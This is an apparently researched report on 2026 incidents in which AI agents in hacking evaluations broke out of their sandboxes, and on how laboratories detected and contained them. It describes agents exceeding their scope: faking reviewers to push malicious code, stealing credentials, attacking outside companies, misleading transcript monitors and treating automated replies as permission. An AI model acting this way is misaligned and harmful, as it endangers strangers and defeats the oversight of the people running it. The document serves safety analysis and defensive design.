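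The earliest widely discussed case of an agent emailing outsiders was a simulation. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic described tests in which it gave the model evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users, access to a command line and an instruction to take initiative. The model often took drastic action, such as emailing law-enforcement bodies and the media. No one received these emails, but a working account would have sent them to people who could investigate the accused. An agent that sees only part of a company's records could easily accuse the wrong person. In 2026, Mythos 5 wrote to people to get its task done rather than to report them.

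### Why a person at the other end is different

A software registry applies the same checks to every upload, and an agent that fails them has to find a way around them. But a maintainer who doubts a change may reconsider if other reviewers vouch for it, which is presumably why Mythos 5 invented reviewers. An operator also can't protect the public from persuasion with a software patch like the one JFrog had for Artifactory. If one maintainer accepts a malicious change, it may reach everyone who installs the software.

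People can also refuse, as they did in AISI's tests. They were software developers looking at code, with long experience of suspicious contributions, rather than the unwary outsiders Babcock and colleagues had worried about. The charity workers and journalists on AI Village's mailing lists would have had much less information to judge by if those emails had been malicious.

A person's judgement offers no protection if an AI assistant acts on a message first. Mythos 5 addressed the maintainers and any coding assistants they might be using at the same time, with different material for each. As more people let assistants read their mail and sort through proposed changes, messages to a person may increasingly reach an assistant that has that person's permissions.

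Email and public posts also let people send information back to the agents. AI Village reports that people, and agents from outside the project, sometimes email its agents with suggestions or distractions, which the agents often ignore. These messages are a nuisance in an experiment, but in a capability test a helpful reply could give the agent the answer.

A person who receives a strange message can raise the alarm, but the warning does not always reach the operator. The AI Village email named the project, so Pike's complaint quickly reached the people who could change the agents' instructions. Some of those outraged still blamed Anthropic, which had no part in the experiment, because the email was signed with the name of its model. In AISI's case, the agent posed as invented developers. The GitHub user who spotted the malware could warn the project's maintainers, but had no way of knowing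 that a government laboratory was running the account and could have switched it off.

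## How often do agents look for an unapproved channel, and what makes them do it?

The Mythos 5 agent that invented reviewers to win over a software maintainer did so in a single run. One run shows that an agent can do this, but not how often others would. Repeating the test on the live internet would have put more strangers at risk, so AISI built a simulated version and ran it hundreds of times on models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

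### AISI's simulated attacks

AISI developed the test to examine GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it in September 2026. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), language models simulated the whole exercise through a tool called Petri. When the agent typed a command, another model wrote the output a real machine might have returned. The agent could seem to open a GitHub account or email a maintainer, but nothing left AISI. The cyber classifiers were off, as they had been in July.

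Järviniemi and colleagues used the same test to compare eight models. An automated process wrote 100 scenarios, each with a hacking challenge and a specified target. The agent is stuck from the start: it gets a summary of earlier failed attempts, and an internet connection that nobody has mentioned seems to be on by accident. The researchers recorded how far each agent went, from looking into an outside software project to trying to deliver malicious code to it. All the models often looked into outside projects, which harms nobody. The table counts only attempts to deliver malicious code.

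| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason in its reasoning for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
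| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros in the table have different causes. Opus 5.5 held back mostly because an attack would be harmful or out of scope, GPT-5.5 mostly because it expected an attack to be too difficult. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's inclinations might well attack, and the rates for OpenAI's models do rise with capability, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. Opus 4.8's rate may be too low, because it often ran out of room for its transcript before the end.

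There are three published figures for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 60 attacks in 499 runs, or 12%. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reports AISI's later figures of 29.2% for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which are close to those in the table. The 12% and 29.2% figures probably differ because AISI revised the test after the system card came out on 3 September, or counted different behaviour as an attack. The 12% is still useful for measuring the effect of the instructions, because OpenAI also published a figure from runs with a clearer prompt.

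### The effect of stating the scope

In those 499 runs, the prompt didn't say whether the internet was in bounds. When AISI more explicitly ruled out internet access, Astra attacked in 2 of 500 runs. Constantin describes another comparison, on the ten scenarios most likely to provoke an attack. When AISI told the model more plainly that anything not listed was out of scope, full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49.

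The second comparison may exaggerate the effect. If AISI picked the ten scenarios because Astra had attacked often in those same 50 runs, the high attack rate was partly due to chance and would have fallen somewhat on a repeat even with the old prompt. But chance is very unlikely to explain most of a drop from 52% to 8%, and the larger comparison doesn't have this problem.

In a subset of runs especially likely to provoke an attack, Astra considered the scope of its task every time and often exceeded it anyway. Constantin reports that it justified this by saying that nobody would be hurt, that the rules did not prohibit the attack, or that it had run out of alternatives. OpenAI found a similar habit in its models' coding work, where they tend to assume an action is allowed unless someone has explicitly and unambiguously prohibited it. This habit would explain why one clear sentence made such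 a difference.

Testers should always include a clear sentence because it takes no effort, but they can't rely on it for containment. At a rate of 2 in 500, a laboratory that ran such a test 10,000 times should expect about 40 attacks. In AISI's replays of the July incident, Mythos 5 also sometimes attacked after reading an explicit instruction not to.

### Models that see through the simulation

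The simulation could make these rates too high or too low. Astra's reasoning included the correct statement that its tool results were fabricated in 89% of runs, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and fewer than 10% for the other models. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that nobody can be hurt, AISI's figure overstates the danger.

The newer Claude models may look safer than they are. They often suspected that the exercise was testing their alignment, meaning whether they behave as intended, and models that suspect this generally don't attack. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the drop from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 reflects better alignment. Mythos 5 raised this suspicion in only 2% of runs, although it identified the purpose 45% of the time when asked afterwards.

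AISI recommends treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model writes that it is in a simulation. This seems right, because Mythos 5 made a similar claim in July about a real maintainer. Mythos 5's 60% rate is the most believable of the high rates, since the model had already attacked outsiders on the live internet.

OpenAI ran its own tests without its production safeguards, and in these Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

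| What the agent did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Looked for a way around a barrier, such as a refusal of access, at maximum reasoning effort | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted, off-limits service during very hard hacking tasks, at maximum reasoning effort | 55.4% | 0% |
| Speculated during those hacking tasks about contacting other agents | 43% | Under 4% |
| Engaged with a message board that it came across | 84% | 27% |
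| Followed the board's improper instructions | 52% | 0% |

The message board was simulated, and OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke the behaviour, so the 84% figure does not estimate how often GPT-5.6 Sol would use a board in ordinary work. Astra arguably tried to contact another agent in 0.2% of the hacking runs.

Astra behaves better than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's tests but worse in AISI's. Astra's awareness that AISI's tool results were fabricated may account for some of this. The difference in targets may also matter. OpenAI's planted service was part of the test's own infrastructure, like the package mirror in July, while AISI's scenarios tempt the agent to attack an outside project. OpenAI says that it didn't train Astra on planted services like these, but it does penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in training, and that training may have carried over better to one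 kind of target than the other. AISI was running follow-up experiments on the effect of simulation awareness when OpenAI published the system card.

Serious overreach was rare when OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. An automated monitor flagged 73 serious cases for GPT-5.6 Sol, about 1 in 740 tasks, and 34 for Astra. These cases include deleting data, disabling monitoring and uploading sensitive material to unapproved services, so only some involve out-of-band channels. Agents in hacking tests seek unapproved routes far more often, which is a reason to contain those tests carefully but not to expect the same rate elsewhere.

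### Why the incident counts are not rates

The real incidents of 2026 also produced counts, and it is tempting to turn these into rates and rank the companies.

| Tests | What was counted | Number | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's hacking tests, first search | Runs that got into real outside systems | 6 | About 141,000 transcripts |
| Claude transcripts of many kinds, wider search | The same | 7 | About 481 million transcripts |
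| One hacking challenge in the UK, July | Runs with unsanctioned action on the live internet | 10 | 122 runs |
| OpenAI's package mirror, 8 to 13 July | Agents that joined the main message board | About 1,200 | Tens of thousands of agents |

The rates work out to about 1 in 23,500 for Anthropic's first search, 1 in 12 for AISI and perhaps a few per cent for OpenAI. These rates are weak evidence of whose models are safest, because they depend heavily on which transcripts are searched. Anthropic found its fourth incident in a separate batch of transcripts that its first search had missed, and the wider search that followed found no further cases as serious. The count rose from six runs to seven, but the apparent rate fell by a factor of nearly 3,000 without the models becoming any safer, because the wider search included hundreds of millions of transcripts from other kinds of work.

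A useful rate would divide by the number of runs in which an agent had both a way out and a reason to take it. AISI's 122 runs come closest, since the agents in all of them had internet access and faced the same difficult challenge. Anthropic counted 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have obtained internet access, but Claude may have solved many of those tasks without needing it. Nobody has published the equivalent number for OpenAI.

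The events also differ in seriousness. An OpenAI agent that posted one question on the message board counts towards the 1,200, while an agent in Anthropic's tests counts only if it got into a stranger's system. The runs were not independent either. Agents at OpenAI learned of the board from one another, so one agent's discovery could lead hundreds more to use it. In AISI's tests, later agents reused accounts and files that an earlier one had left on GitHub. In four of Anthropic's seven runs, agents attempted the same exercise and attacked the same company.

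Comparisons within one test are more informative. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs at AISI. The other six models together did so in 1 of 79. All seven models faced the same challenge with the same open internet access, so the difference must come largely from the models, even allowing for the runs that influenced one another.

### Tasks that the agent cannot finish

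In most of these incidents, the agent was stuck before it looked for an unapproved channel, often because a file, a practice target or a necessary instruction was missing. OpenAI says it did not mean to make the spreadsheet task in May impossible, and that the package mirror was one of the few tools the agent had.

Simulations offer some evidence that impossible tasks cause this behaviour. In an Anthropic hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. In AISI's scenarios, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in only 1% and 0.3% of runs, respectively. The tests differ in other ways, including what counts as harmful, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the lack of a permitted solution. Anthropic's newer models also acted harmfully only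 after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Even so, the same model's rate differed thirtyfold between tests, so quoting any of these percentages without describing the task can mislead readers.

Anthropic's tests had never included a hacking exercise that both lacked a solution within its scope and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. Anthropic has now added one to its pre-release tests and is repairing or removing training tasks that reward bad behaviour.

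Repairing broken tasks is worthwhile, but it can't remove the problem, because a test of dangerous capabilities has to include tasks that are too hard for the current model. Otherwise the laboratory won't find out where the model's abilities end. When OpenAI selected some of the hardest problems in ExploitGym, the hacking test its agents were taking in July, Astra solved 1.3% of them. After many hours of failure, a task that is too hard may look to the agent much like a broken one. Testers should therefore expect some of their agents to be stuck at any given time, and contain them on that assumption.

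### Persistence, training and prompts

An agent that gets stuck can give up instead of breaking rules. OpenAI's technical report on the July incident describes persistence as valuable but liable to amplify misalignment. Customers want an agent to try another way when a package fails to install, but the same persistence becomes a problem when someone has blocked the agent on purpose. GPT-5.6 Sol's 64% in the test of barriers suggests that it often failed to distinguish deliberate blocks from ordinary failures, although most of those barriers were in low-stakes office tasks.

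During training, developers reward agents for finishing tasks. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that this causes both the attacks and the agents' poor excuses for them, but they describe their evidence as relatively indirect because they lack information about how the companies train their models.

Anthropic found no single root cause for biased reasoning, its term for reading evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. It looked for this reasoning in its models and training data back to the Claude 4 series. Some training transcripts contained it, but it didn't become more common as training went on, which is evidence against the simple theory that the rewards teach it. Adding more training tasks aimed at good behaviour did reduce it. These findings cover only biased reasoning in one company's models, and they don't show whether training also makes agents too persistent.

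OpenAI's research model trained while the first message board was available, so it may have learned that looking for such channels is useful. The model made up a large share of the agents in the July attack, but that is weak evidence of such learning unless we know how many agents of each kind OpenAI was running.

The models in July also lacked the system prompts (standing instructions that come before the user's request) and automatic review that OpenAI uses in its products. Tests of office work give an idea of how much such instructions can help. OpenAI compared agents with and without a policy on when to stop and get the user's approval:

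| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised outside communication | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Data leaks | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorised transactions by four-fifths but its unauthorised outside communication by only about a third. An agent can easily recognise that a purchase needs approval, but it may be less obvious that a message or an upload does, perhaps because agents send so much information in ordinary work. The policy improved Astra's behaviour only a little and didn't reduce its data leaks at all. Changing the model made a larger difference than changing the prompt.

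### Misaligned models or badly run tests?

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures (mistakes by the people running the test, such as leaving a connection open) than to alignment failures. By September it had named two forms of misalignment, biased reasoning and recklessness, which it defines as a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. It considers these more severe examples of known problems rather than a new kind of misalignment, because each agent worked alone on its assigned task and never tried to hide its actions. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all the incidents.

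OpenAI likewise accepts that its models misbehaved. In its system card for Astra, it cites the Hugging Face attack as an example of severe misaligned behaviour. But in its technical report, it calls the agents' actions an unintended by-product of trying to solve the tests and says the conditions differed from those in which customers use its models.

AISI was quicker to mention its own part. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* quotes AISI's admission that "our evaluation design choices and specific configurations enabled the behaviour" to some degree. AISI also said that its agents' proactive behaviour had surprised it. It had less reason for surprise than most, because on 21 July, a few days before the incident, it had published its finding that models cheated in all its cyber capability evaluations. Attacking a third party is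 much worse than cheating on a test, but in both cases the agent ignores the intended way to do its task. In October, AISI (2026) added that alignment failures had also contributed, while insisting that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves.

There is evidence for both explanations. Mythos 5 acted against outsiders far more often than other models did in the same environment. But a clearer statement of scope also stopped most of Astra's simulated attacks without any change to the model. The incidents required both a model that would use an unapproved channel and an operator who had left one open, and correcting either problem would have prevented most of the harm.

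The label still matters because it determines who has to fix what. "Operational failure" attributes the problem to Irregular's network settings and AISI's decision to allow internet access, while "misalignment" attributes it to the developers' training and implies that it will recur even where the network is set up correctly. Anthropic deserves some credit for changing its mind, since doing so moved responsibility from a supplier's environment towards its own product. But the operational explanation is more useful to someone about to run a hacking test, because a tester can close a connection now, and nobody yet knows how to train a model that reliably stays in scope.

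### Would it help if agents could report a broken task?

A stuck agent has better options if it can tell someone. Opus 4.6 repeatedly tried to quit, and the research model was ready to quit in Anthropic's reruns, which suggests that some agents would take an approved way out.

Astra's behaviour in AISI's simulations suggests the same thing. According to OpenAI, it tried to ask the user for permission in 81% of cases, but in 27% it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. Constantin reports that the automated reply told the model to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes took this as permission, even after noting that no human had written it. The reply was an unfortunate choice because it left the decision to an agent that had just expressed doubt. "No" or "stop until someone answers" would be a safer default.

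Wijk and colleagues found that the agents involved in the Hugging Face attack seldom considered asking a human for help, even though some asked other agents within minutes of finding the message board. This may have been reasonable, since an agent in an automated test typically works for hours without hearing from a person, while the board was full of replies. Providing a way to contact staff would probably achieve little unless the prompt mentioned it, using it did not lower the agent's score, and somebody answered.

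Giving agents a way to give up could also lead a laboratory to underestimate what a model can do, because an agent might report a hard task as broken and stop. Anthropic's reruns don't address this, because the target in them really had disappeared. A laboratory could measure how often this happens by mixing broken tasks with hard but solvable ones and checking which the agent reports. It could also have staff review each report and send the agent back to work if the task is sound.

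The agents that most need a way to ask for help may be the least likely to use it. When Mythos 5 didn't attack in AISI's scenarios, it mostly cited practical obstacles, which suggests that it would keep looking for a way through where Astra might ask for help. Nobody appears to have tested whether an offer of help would reduce Mythos 5's 80% rate in Anthropic's unsolvable exercise, although the experiment would need only a few extra lines in the prompt.

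## How were these incidents noticed, and why so late?

Agents seldom told staff that they had found a way out, so operators had to discover the incidents themselves. This took AISI about three days, OpenAI either 11 or 54 days depending on where the count starts, and Anthropic about seven months in the worst case.

| Incident | First unapproved outside contact | First sign that staff saw | Effective response | What raised the alarm |
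|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, original package mirror | 26 May | Around 26 May | 5 July: OpenAI took the mirror offline | The mirror crashed |
| OpenAI, rebuilt mirror | 8 July | 19 July | 19–20 July: OpenAI stopped the runs and blocked the test | Alert on identity-related requests |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | 28 July: AISI ended all runs within an hour | Alert on traffic to the Tor network |
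| Anthropic, first three incidents | April for the earliest, 18 July for the PyPI package | 23 July | 23 July: Anthropic halted all its cyber tests | A review of old transcripts |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | None possible, as the run was long over | Gathering transcripts for METR |

The 11-day figure for OpenAI runs from 8 July, when agents got out through the rebuilt mirror, to the alert on 19 July. The 54-day figure runs from 26 May, when agents first used the original mirror as a relay, to the same alert. The longer figure better measures how long OpenAI had a problem it didn't understand, although its repairs closed the route for a couple of days in early July.

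All these delays come from incidents that somebody eventually found. If others remain undiscovered, the typical delay is longer.

### What OpenAI saw before 19 July

Most of the 54 days were a delay in acting. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw internet access that the rules did not allow. OpenAI has not explained what that team did about it.

On 27 June, the day after agents gained administrator rights on the mirror, a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which services respond. Responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym, the hacking test, and worked out that agents were using the mirror as an improvised message board and to reach other parts of the network. This diagnosis was essentially right, and it came two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The on-call staff then advised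 that there was no need to stop the run.

The agents carried on for another week, until their traffic brought the mirror down late on 4 July. OpenAI seems to have treated this as an outage at first. Responders opened a security incident on 5 July, after they noticed unusual activity while restoring the service.

Even then, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or see why the agents' messages mattered, although on-call staff had identified the board eight days earlier. OpenAI roughly fixed the flaw behind the stolen administrator rights and moved on, as leaders who knew only about that theft could reasonably have done. If they had also known that agents had been swapping information through the mirror since May, they would have had reason to doubt that one repair was enough. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July,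 and agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC.

### The alert that led to a stop

At 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual requests from the package mirror's roles to the systems that manage identities and permissions. It was about five in the morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. By then agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that raised the alert.

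That alert concerned a later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The attack on Hugging Face had ended six days earlier, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that its monitoring detected it. If the agents had left OpenAI's cloud accounts alone on 19 July, the company would probably have had to learn of its role from Hugging Face.

Hugging Face had reacted faster. Agents first extracted confidential data from its servers early on 11 July, and the company cut off their network access on 13 July, less than two and a half days later. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

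The stolen credentials that OpenAI found at its agents' drop point connected the two investigations on 20 July. Hugging Face also reported that the network name of OpenAI's package mirror had appeared in its investigation. That clue would probably have led to OpenAI eventually, even without the alert.

Hugging Face's detection had its own weaknesses. In its first disclosure, Hugging Face said it had found the intrusion by correlating security signals, which a system based on language models had separated from daily noise. It later published a detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). According to noze's summary, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several security tools produced signals during the attack, but the alerts were rated less severe than they should have been and were not connected while the attack was under way. Both accounts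 can be true if the signals were connected late. Most of the attack fell on a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

Working out what had happened was also hard. The agents had disguised much of their traffic, so a simple scan of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, according to noze. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the requests were full of attack code. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, on its own machines.

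OpenAI took much longer to shut down the model than to stop the test. By 23 July it had reported that all work with the research model's family had stopped, but it later found another version still in light use and shut that down on 29 July. OpenAI is now building a tool to halt tests across the company by type of task or agent, which its responders evidently could not easily do in July.

OpenAI engaged outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings, but doesn't say whether they checked what OpenAI's staff saw and when. Wijk and colleagues did not check this, because the agreed scope of their work excluded OpenAI's investigation process. The admissions about May and June are easier to believe because they are unflattering, but OpenAI chose which signals to describe.

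### AISI and the Tor alert

AISI's security monitoring raised an alert on the morning of 28 July, about three days after its agents' first unsanctioned action. It had detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious change it had submitted to a public software project. AISI declared a security incident, stopped all related tests and disabled its staff's access to the most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, it had ended every run and isolated the machines.

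An hour is a good response time, but AISI was lucky to get the alert. The agent had used Tor to get past some of GitHub's restrictions. If it had reached GitHub over an ordinary connection, its traffic would have looked much like that of an agent downloading tools, which AISI allowed. The fake identities, the emails to maintainers and the malicious code set off no alarm at AISI. AISI acknowledges that it caught the activity through general monitoring after the fact, and that dedicated real-time monitoring of the test could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

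At least one stranger noticed before AISI did. AISI's diagram of the main run, reproduced by Willison, shows that the GitHub user publicly warned about malware while the agent was still working.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. It had resumed most of its testing by 1 October, with real-time monitoring in place, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

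### Anthropic's search through old transcripts

Anthropic found its incidents by searching its records, not through an alarm. It began the search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public disclosure, looking for signs that Claude had also reached the internet from a test that should have been sealed off. It halted all its cyber tests the same day, identified three incidents by the next day, and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July.

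The earliest of these incidents dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. The malicious package on PyPI was only five days old when the review started. That delay was shorter because OpenAI's disclosure happened to come three days after the upload, not because of Anthropic's monitoring.

When Anthropic published its findings on 30 July, it had made contact with two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Claude had used basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords, and a login with a valid password looks much like any other login. A laboratory therefore can't assume that a victim will report an intrusion.

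The review covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have obtained internet access. Anthropic used AI agents to search the transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose quickly. The agents missed a set of transcripts from tests that had also been online. Anthropic came across these in August while assembling files for METR's investigation, and found the January incident among them, about seven months after it happened.

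Anthropic hasn't explained exactly how the search went wrong. But any search that begins with the tests believed to have internet access can miss the ones that nobody knew had it.

The second search avoided this problem by looking for traces of the internet in the transcripts themselves. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million of about 481 million transcripts because they contained signs such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again, which is reassuring, though Anthropic already knew what those looked like.

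An agent's reasoning can also mislead AI reviewers. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read this reasoning after a run, the monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat its surroundings as simulated.

In the January run, the agent tried and failed to quit eight times, a clue that would have been easy to spot without AI. A count of failed commands could have led someone to open the transcript that month.

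### A case that outsiders pieced together

PyPI made the fastest detection in any of these incidents, removing the malicious package after roughly an hour, whereas Anthropic took months to find its earliest cases. But PyPI had no reason to connect the package with an AI company's test, so the agent kept running.

In September, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) at Asymmetric Security, an outside company, investigated reports that OpenAI agents had been targeting the Australian government and other organisations since March. *Rogue Agents Investigation* describes their work, which took 48 hours and used only public data. They found that agents had got into staging environments, which are copies of websites that developers use to try out changes, and had probed the sites of bodies such as the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Mayo Clinic.

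The agents appeared to be collecting health, trade and university statistics, possibly for an evaluation. When they had trouble getting the data, they used outside services to get around the limits of their sandbox. On 21 June one of them posted a message on a public wiki asking for Australian prescription figures and for ways to retrieve them. An administrator saw the page and later deleted it, perhaps taking it for spam.

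The attribution to OpenAI is less certain here than in the July incident, because the investigators had no access to OpenAI's records. If they are right about the dates, some of this activity took place after OpenAI had restricted its research network in July. Evidence was also lost because of the delay. Majid and colleagues could not rule out that agents had reached sensitive data, because some records no longer existed or were unavailable.

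### Why the signs did not lead to a stop

OpenAI and AISI both relied on security tools that look for intruders in an organisation's network. These tools picked up side effects of the agents' activity, such as a port sweep or traffic to Tor, rather than the messages themselves. The agents at OpenAI wrote openly about the message board in their reasoning, but OpenAI's monitoring of agents' reasoning had concentrated on its staff's use of coding agents, not on research runs like these.

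Hacking tests also make alarming events look normal. A port sweep that would worry any security team if it came from an office computer looks like part of the test when it comes from an agent told to hack something. A crash seems unremarkable in a service that thousands of agents are using. The assigned hacking and the heavy use did partly explain these events, which probably made it easier to stop investigating.

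Whoever was on call on Saturday 27 June decided to let the run continue. They had to weigh an odd-looking alert against interrupting other people's research, apparently without a rule for which should take priority. OpenAI observes that behaviour like this does not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety or security incident. It now plans to specify who can pause a test and which behaviours require escalation. Paged staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't quickly establish that an alert is false. Anyone who wants to continue must therefore justify doing so, which seems right for a test with the safeguards off.

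The problem at Anthropic and Irregular was simpler: the transcripts and network logs recorded what had happened, but nobody read the transcripts until another company had an incident. By then, reading them could help explain what went wrong, but not protect anyone during the runs. Anthropic concedes that both companies could have reviewed the transcripts and logs more thoroughly and monitored the runs live.

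### Is this only clear in hindsight?

OpenAI accepts that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. This defence has some merit. Security teams investigate many alerts that come to nothing, and OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts its hacking tests had produced. It also describes the July attack as the first known case of a group of agents attacking someone without authorisation, so its responders had no precedent.

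The same caution applies to OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face, because OpenAI expanded that monitoring after learning what to look for.

The responders on 27 June didn't need hindsight to see that the tests should stop. They had identified both the message board and the use of the mirror to reach further into the network. They couldn't have known that agents would attack Hugging Face, but the test was supposed to keep agents isolated from one another and from OpenAI's other systems, so these findings already showed that the isolation had failed. Stopping would also have caused little delay. When OpenAI did take the mirror offline on 5 July, its cyber tests were running again two days later.

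Anthropic can more plausibly say it was surprised, because it had no warning. Nobody could have read all 141,006 transcripts, and few people would have predicted that an agent would publish malware to solve an exercise. But a program could have checked whether tests meant to be offline were exchanging traffic with public addresses, and nobody would have had to guess what an agent might do once online.

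## How should outbound access be restricted?

AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic all discovered their incidents after agents had reached outside systems. Restricting outbound access can prevent such contact. A laboratory decides most of these restrictions before the agent runs its first command, which helps because a service left out at the start needs no firewall rule, credential or monitoring later.

### Does the test need anything from outside?

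In a simple capture-the-flag exercise, the agent and its target share a private network. If somebody installs the tools beforehand, the agent needs nothing from outside that network.

In July, AISI gave agents open internet access so that they could download tools, though it could have started by allowing only a list of those tools. It now requires teams to justify internet access, and its sandboxing guidelines recommend fitting each sandbox to the evaluation's design.

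Under Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), cyber tests likewise run without internet access by default. If a test of an unreleased model requires access, Anthropic and the outside tester first work out whether they can reliably detect and stop runs that go beyond the declared scope. This condition is demanding, and AISI would have failed it in July, when its alarm went off only because an agent happened to use Tor.

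A justification can also go out of date, as AISI's did, so a laboratory should make this decision again for each new model, even if the test hasn't changed.

### Refuse everything, then supply copies

Once the laboratory knows what the test needs, it can block all other traffic, including name lookups. Blocking by default makes mistakes easier to notice, because an engineer who forgets to allow something will find out when, for example, the agent can't install a package. If traffic is allowed by default, a forgotten block can go unnoticed for months, as happened in Irregular's environment.

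Anthropic has set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. For cyber tests, it allows one outside connection, to the model's API (the service through which software sends requests to the model). It keeps the API keys outside the sandbox, where the agent can't take them. Testers can avoid this connection by running their test software outside the sandbox, as AISI's Inspect does. This is worth doing because a model service can reveal information, as one did in AISI's April experiment.

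Fixed copies can often replace the live services that a test needs. The agent can't contact anyone through a copy, and the operator can remove published answers from it before the run. But the copying must be finished before the agent starts. If a program fetches missing pages when the agent requests them, the copy becomes a cache with a route to the internet, and the agent chooses the addresses. OpenAI's package mirror worked this way.

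OpenAI has taken this idea furthest. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reported the change on 23 October. *数千亿Token测安全，AI仍能“隔墙传话”！OpenAI前沿训练全面断网* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, adds that models now practise browsing and searching on offline web pages, and that their sandboxes can reach only offline resources, not the live internet, other sandboxes or OpenAI's own infrastructure. This is considerably stricter than in August, when OpenAI still allowed high-risk workloads to use a cached web service for some purposes.

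No copy is complete, and an agent that can't find what it needs may look for another way to get it, so the laboratory still has to secure whatever else the sandbox can contact.

### Worked example: a test that needs Python packages

Suppose an agent has to examine a practice server and needs a Python scanning library and a dozen other packages that the library depends on. The laboratory could give the agent direct access to PyPI, a mirror that many runs share, or a read-only snapshot, which is a folder of packages that staff choose before the run.

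| | Live registry | Shared mirror | Read-only snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can read | Everything on PyPI, including packages that someone uploads during the run | Packages, and traces of what other runs have requested | Only the packages that staff chose |
| What it can write | New packages, if it gets an account, and the text of its requests in any case | Cache entries that other runs may read | Nothing outside its own container |
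| What it can reach | PyPI, and anyone who installs its packages | Other runs, and the internet if the mirror has a route onward | Nothing |
| Main remaining problem | Strangers may run the agent's code | The agent may exploit flaws in the mirror's software | Staff may have left out a package that the agent needs |

When access is live, only PyPI's account checks and malware removal protect strangers from the agent, and Mythos 5 got past the account checks. A proxy that refuses uploads would stop an agent from publishing packages, but not from putting information into the names of the packages it requests.

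A shared mirror keeps the agent from contacting PyPI directly, but it lets the agent communicate with other runs. The laboratory could close that channel by starting a new mirror for each run and deleting it afterwards. The agent would still have a route to the internet, because the mirror would fetch packages on request.

To build a snapshot, an engineer installs the tools once on a connected machine with no agent on it, saves every file the installer downloaded, and copies those files into each sandbox. Supplying them as plain files is better than using a package server, because a server is one more program for the agent to attack. With this setup, OpenAI's agents would have had no shared folders to write in and no mirror to send requests through.

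The snapshot takes some staff time to maintain, because packages depend on particular versions of other packages and an agent may reasonably need a tool that nobody expected. The sandbox can record failed package requests so that staff can review them between runs and add the reasonable ones. Some early runs will fail for lack of a tool, and the laboratory should repeat them before drawing conclusions about the model's ability.

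### Separate credentials and storage for each run

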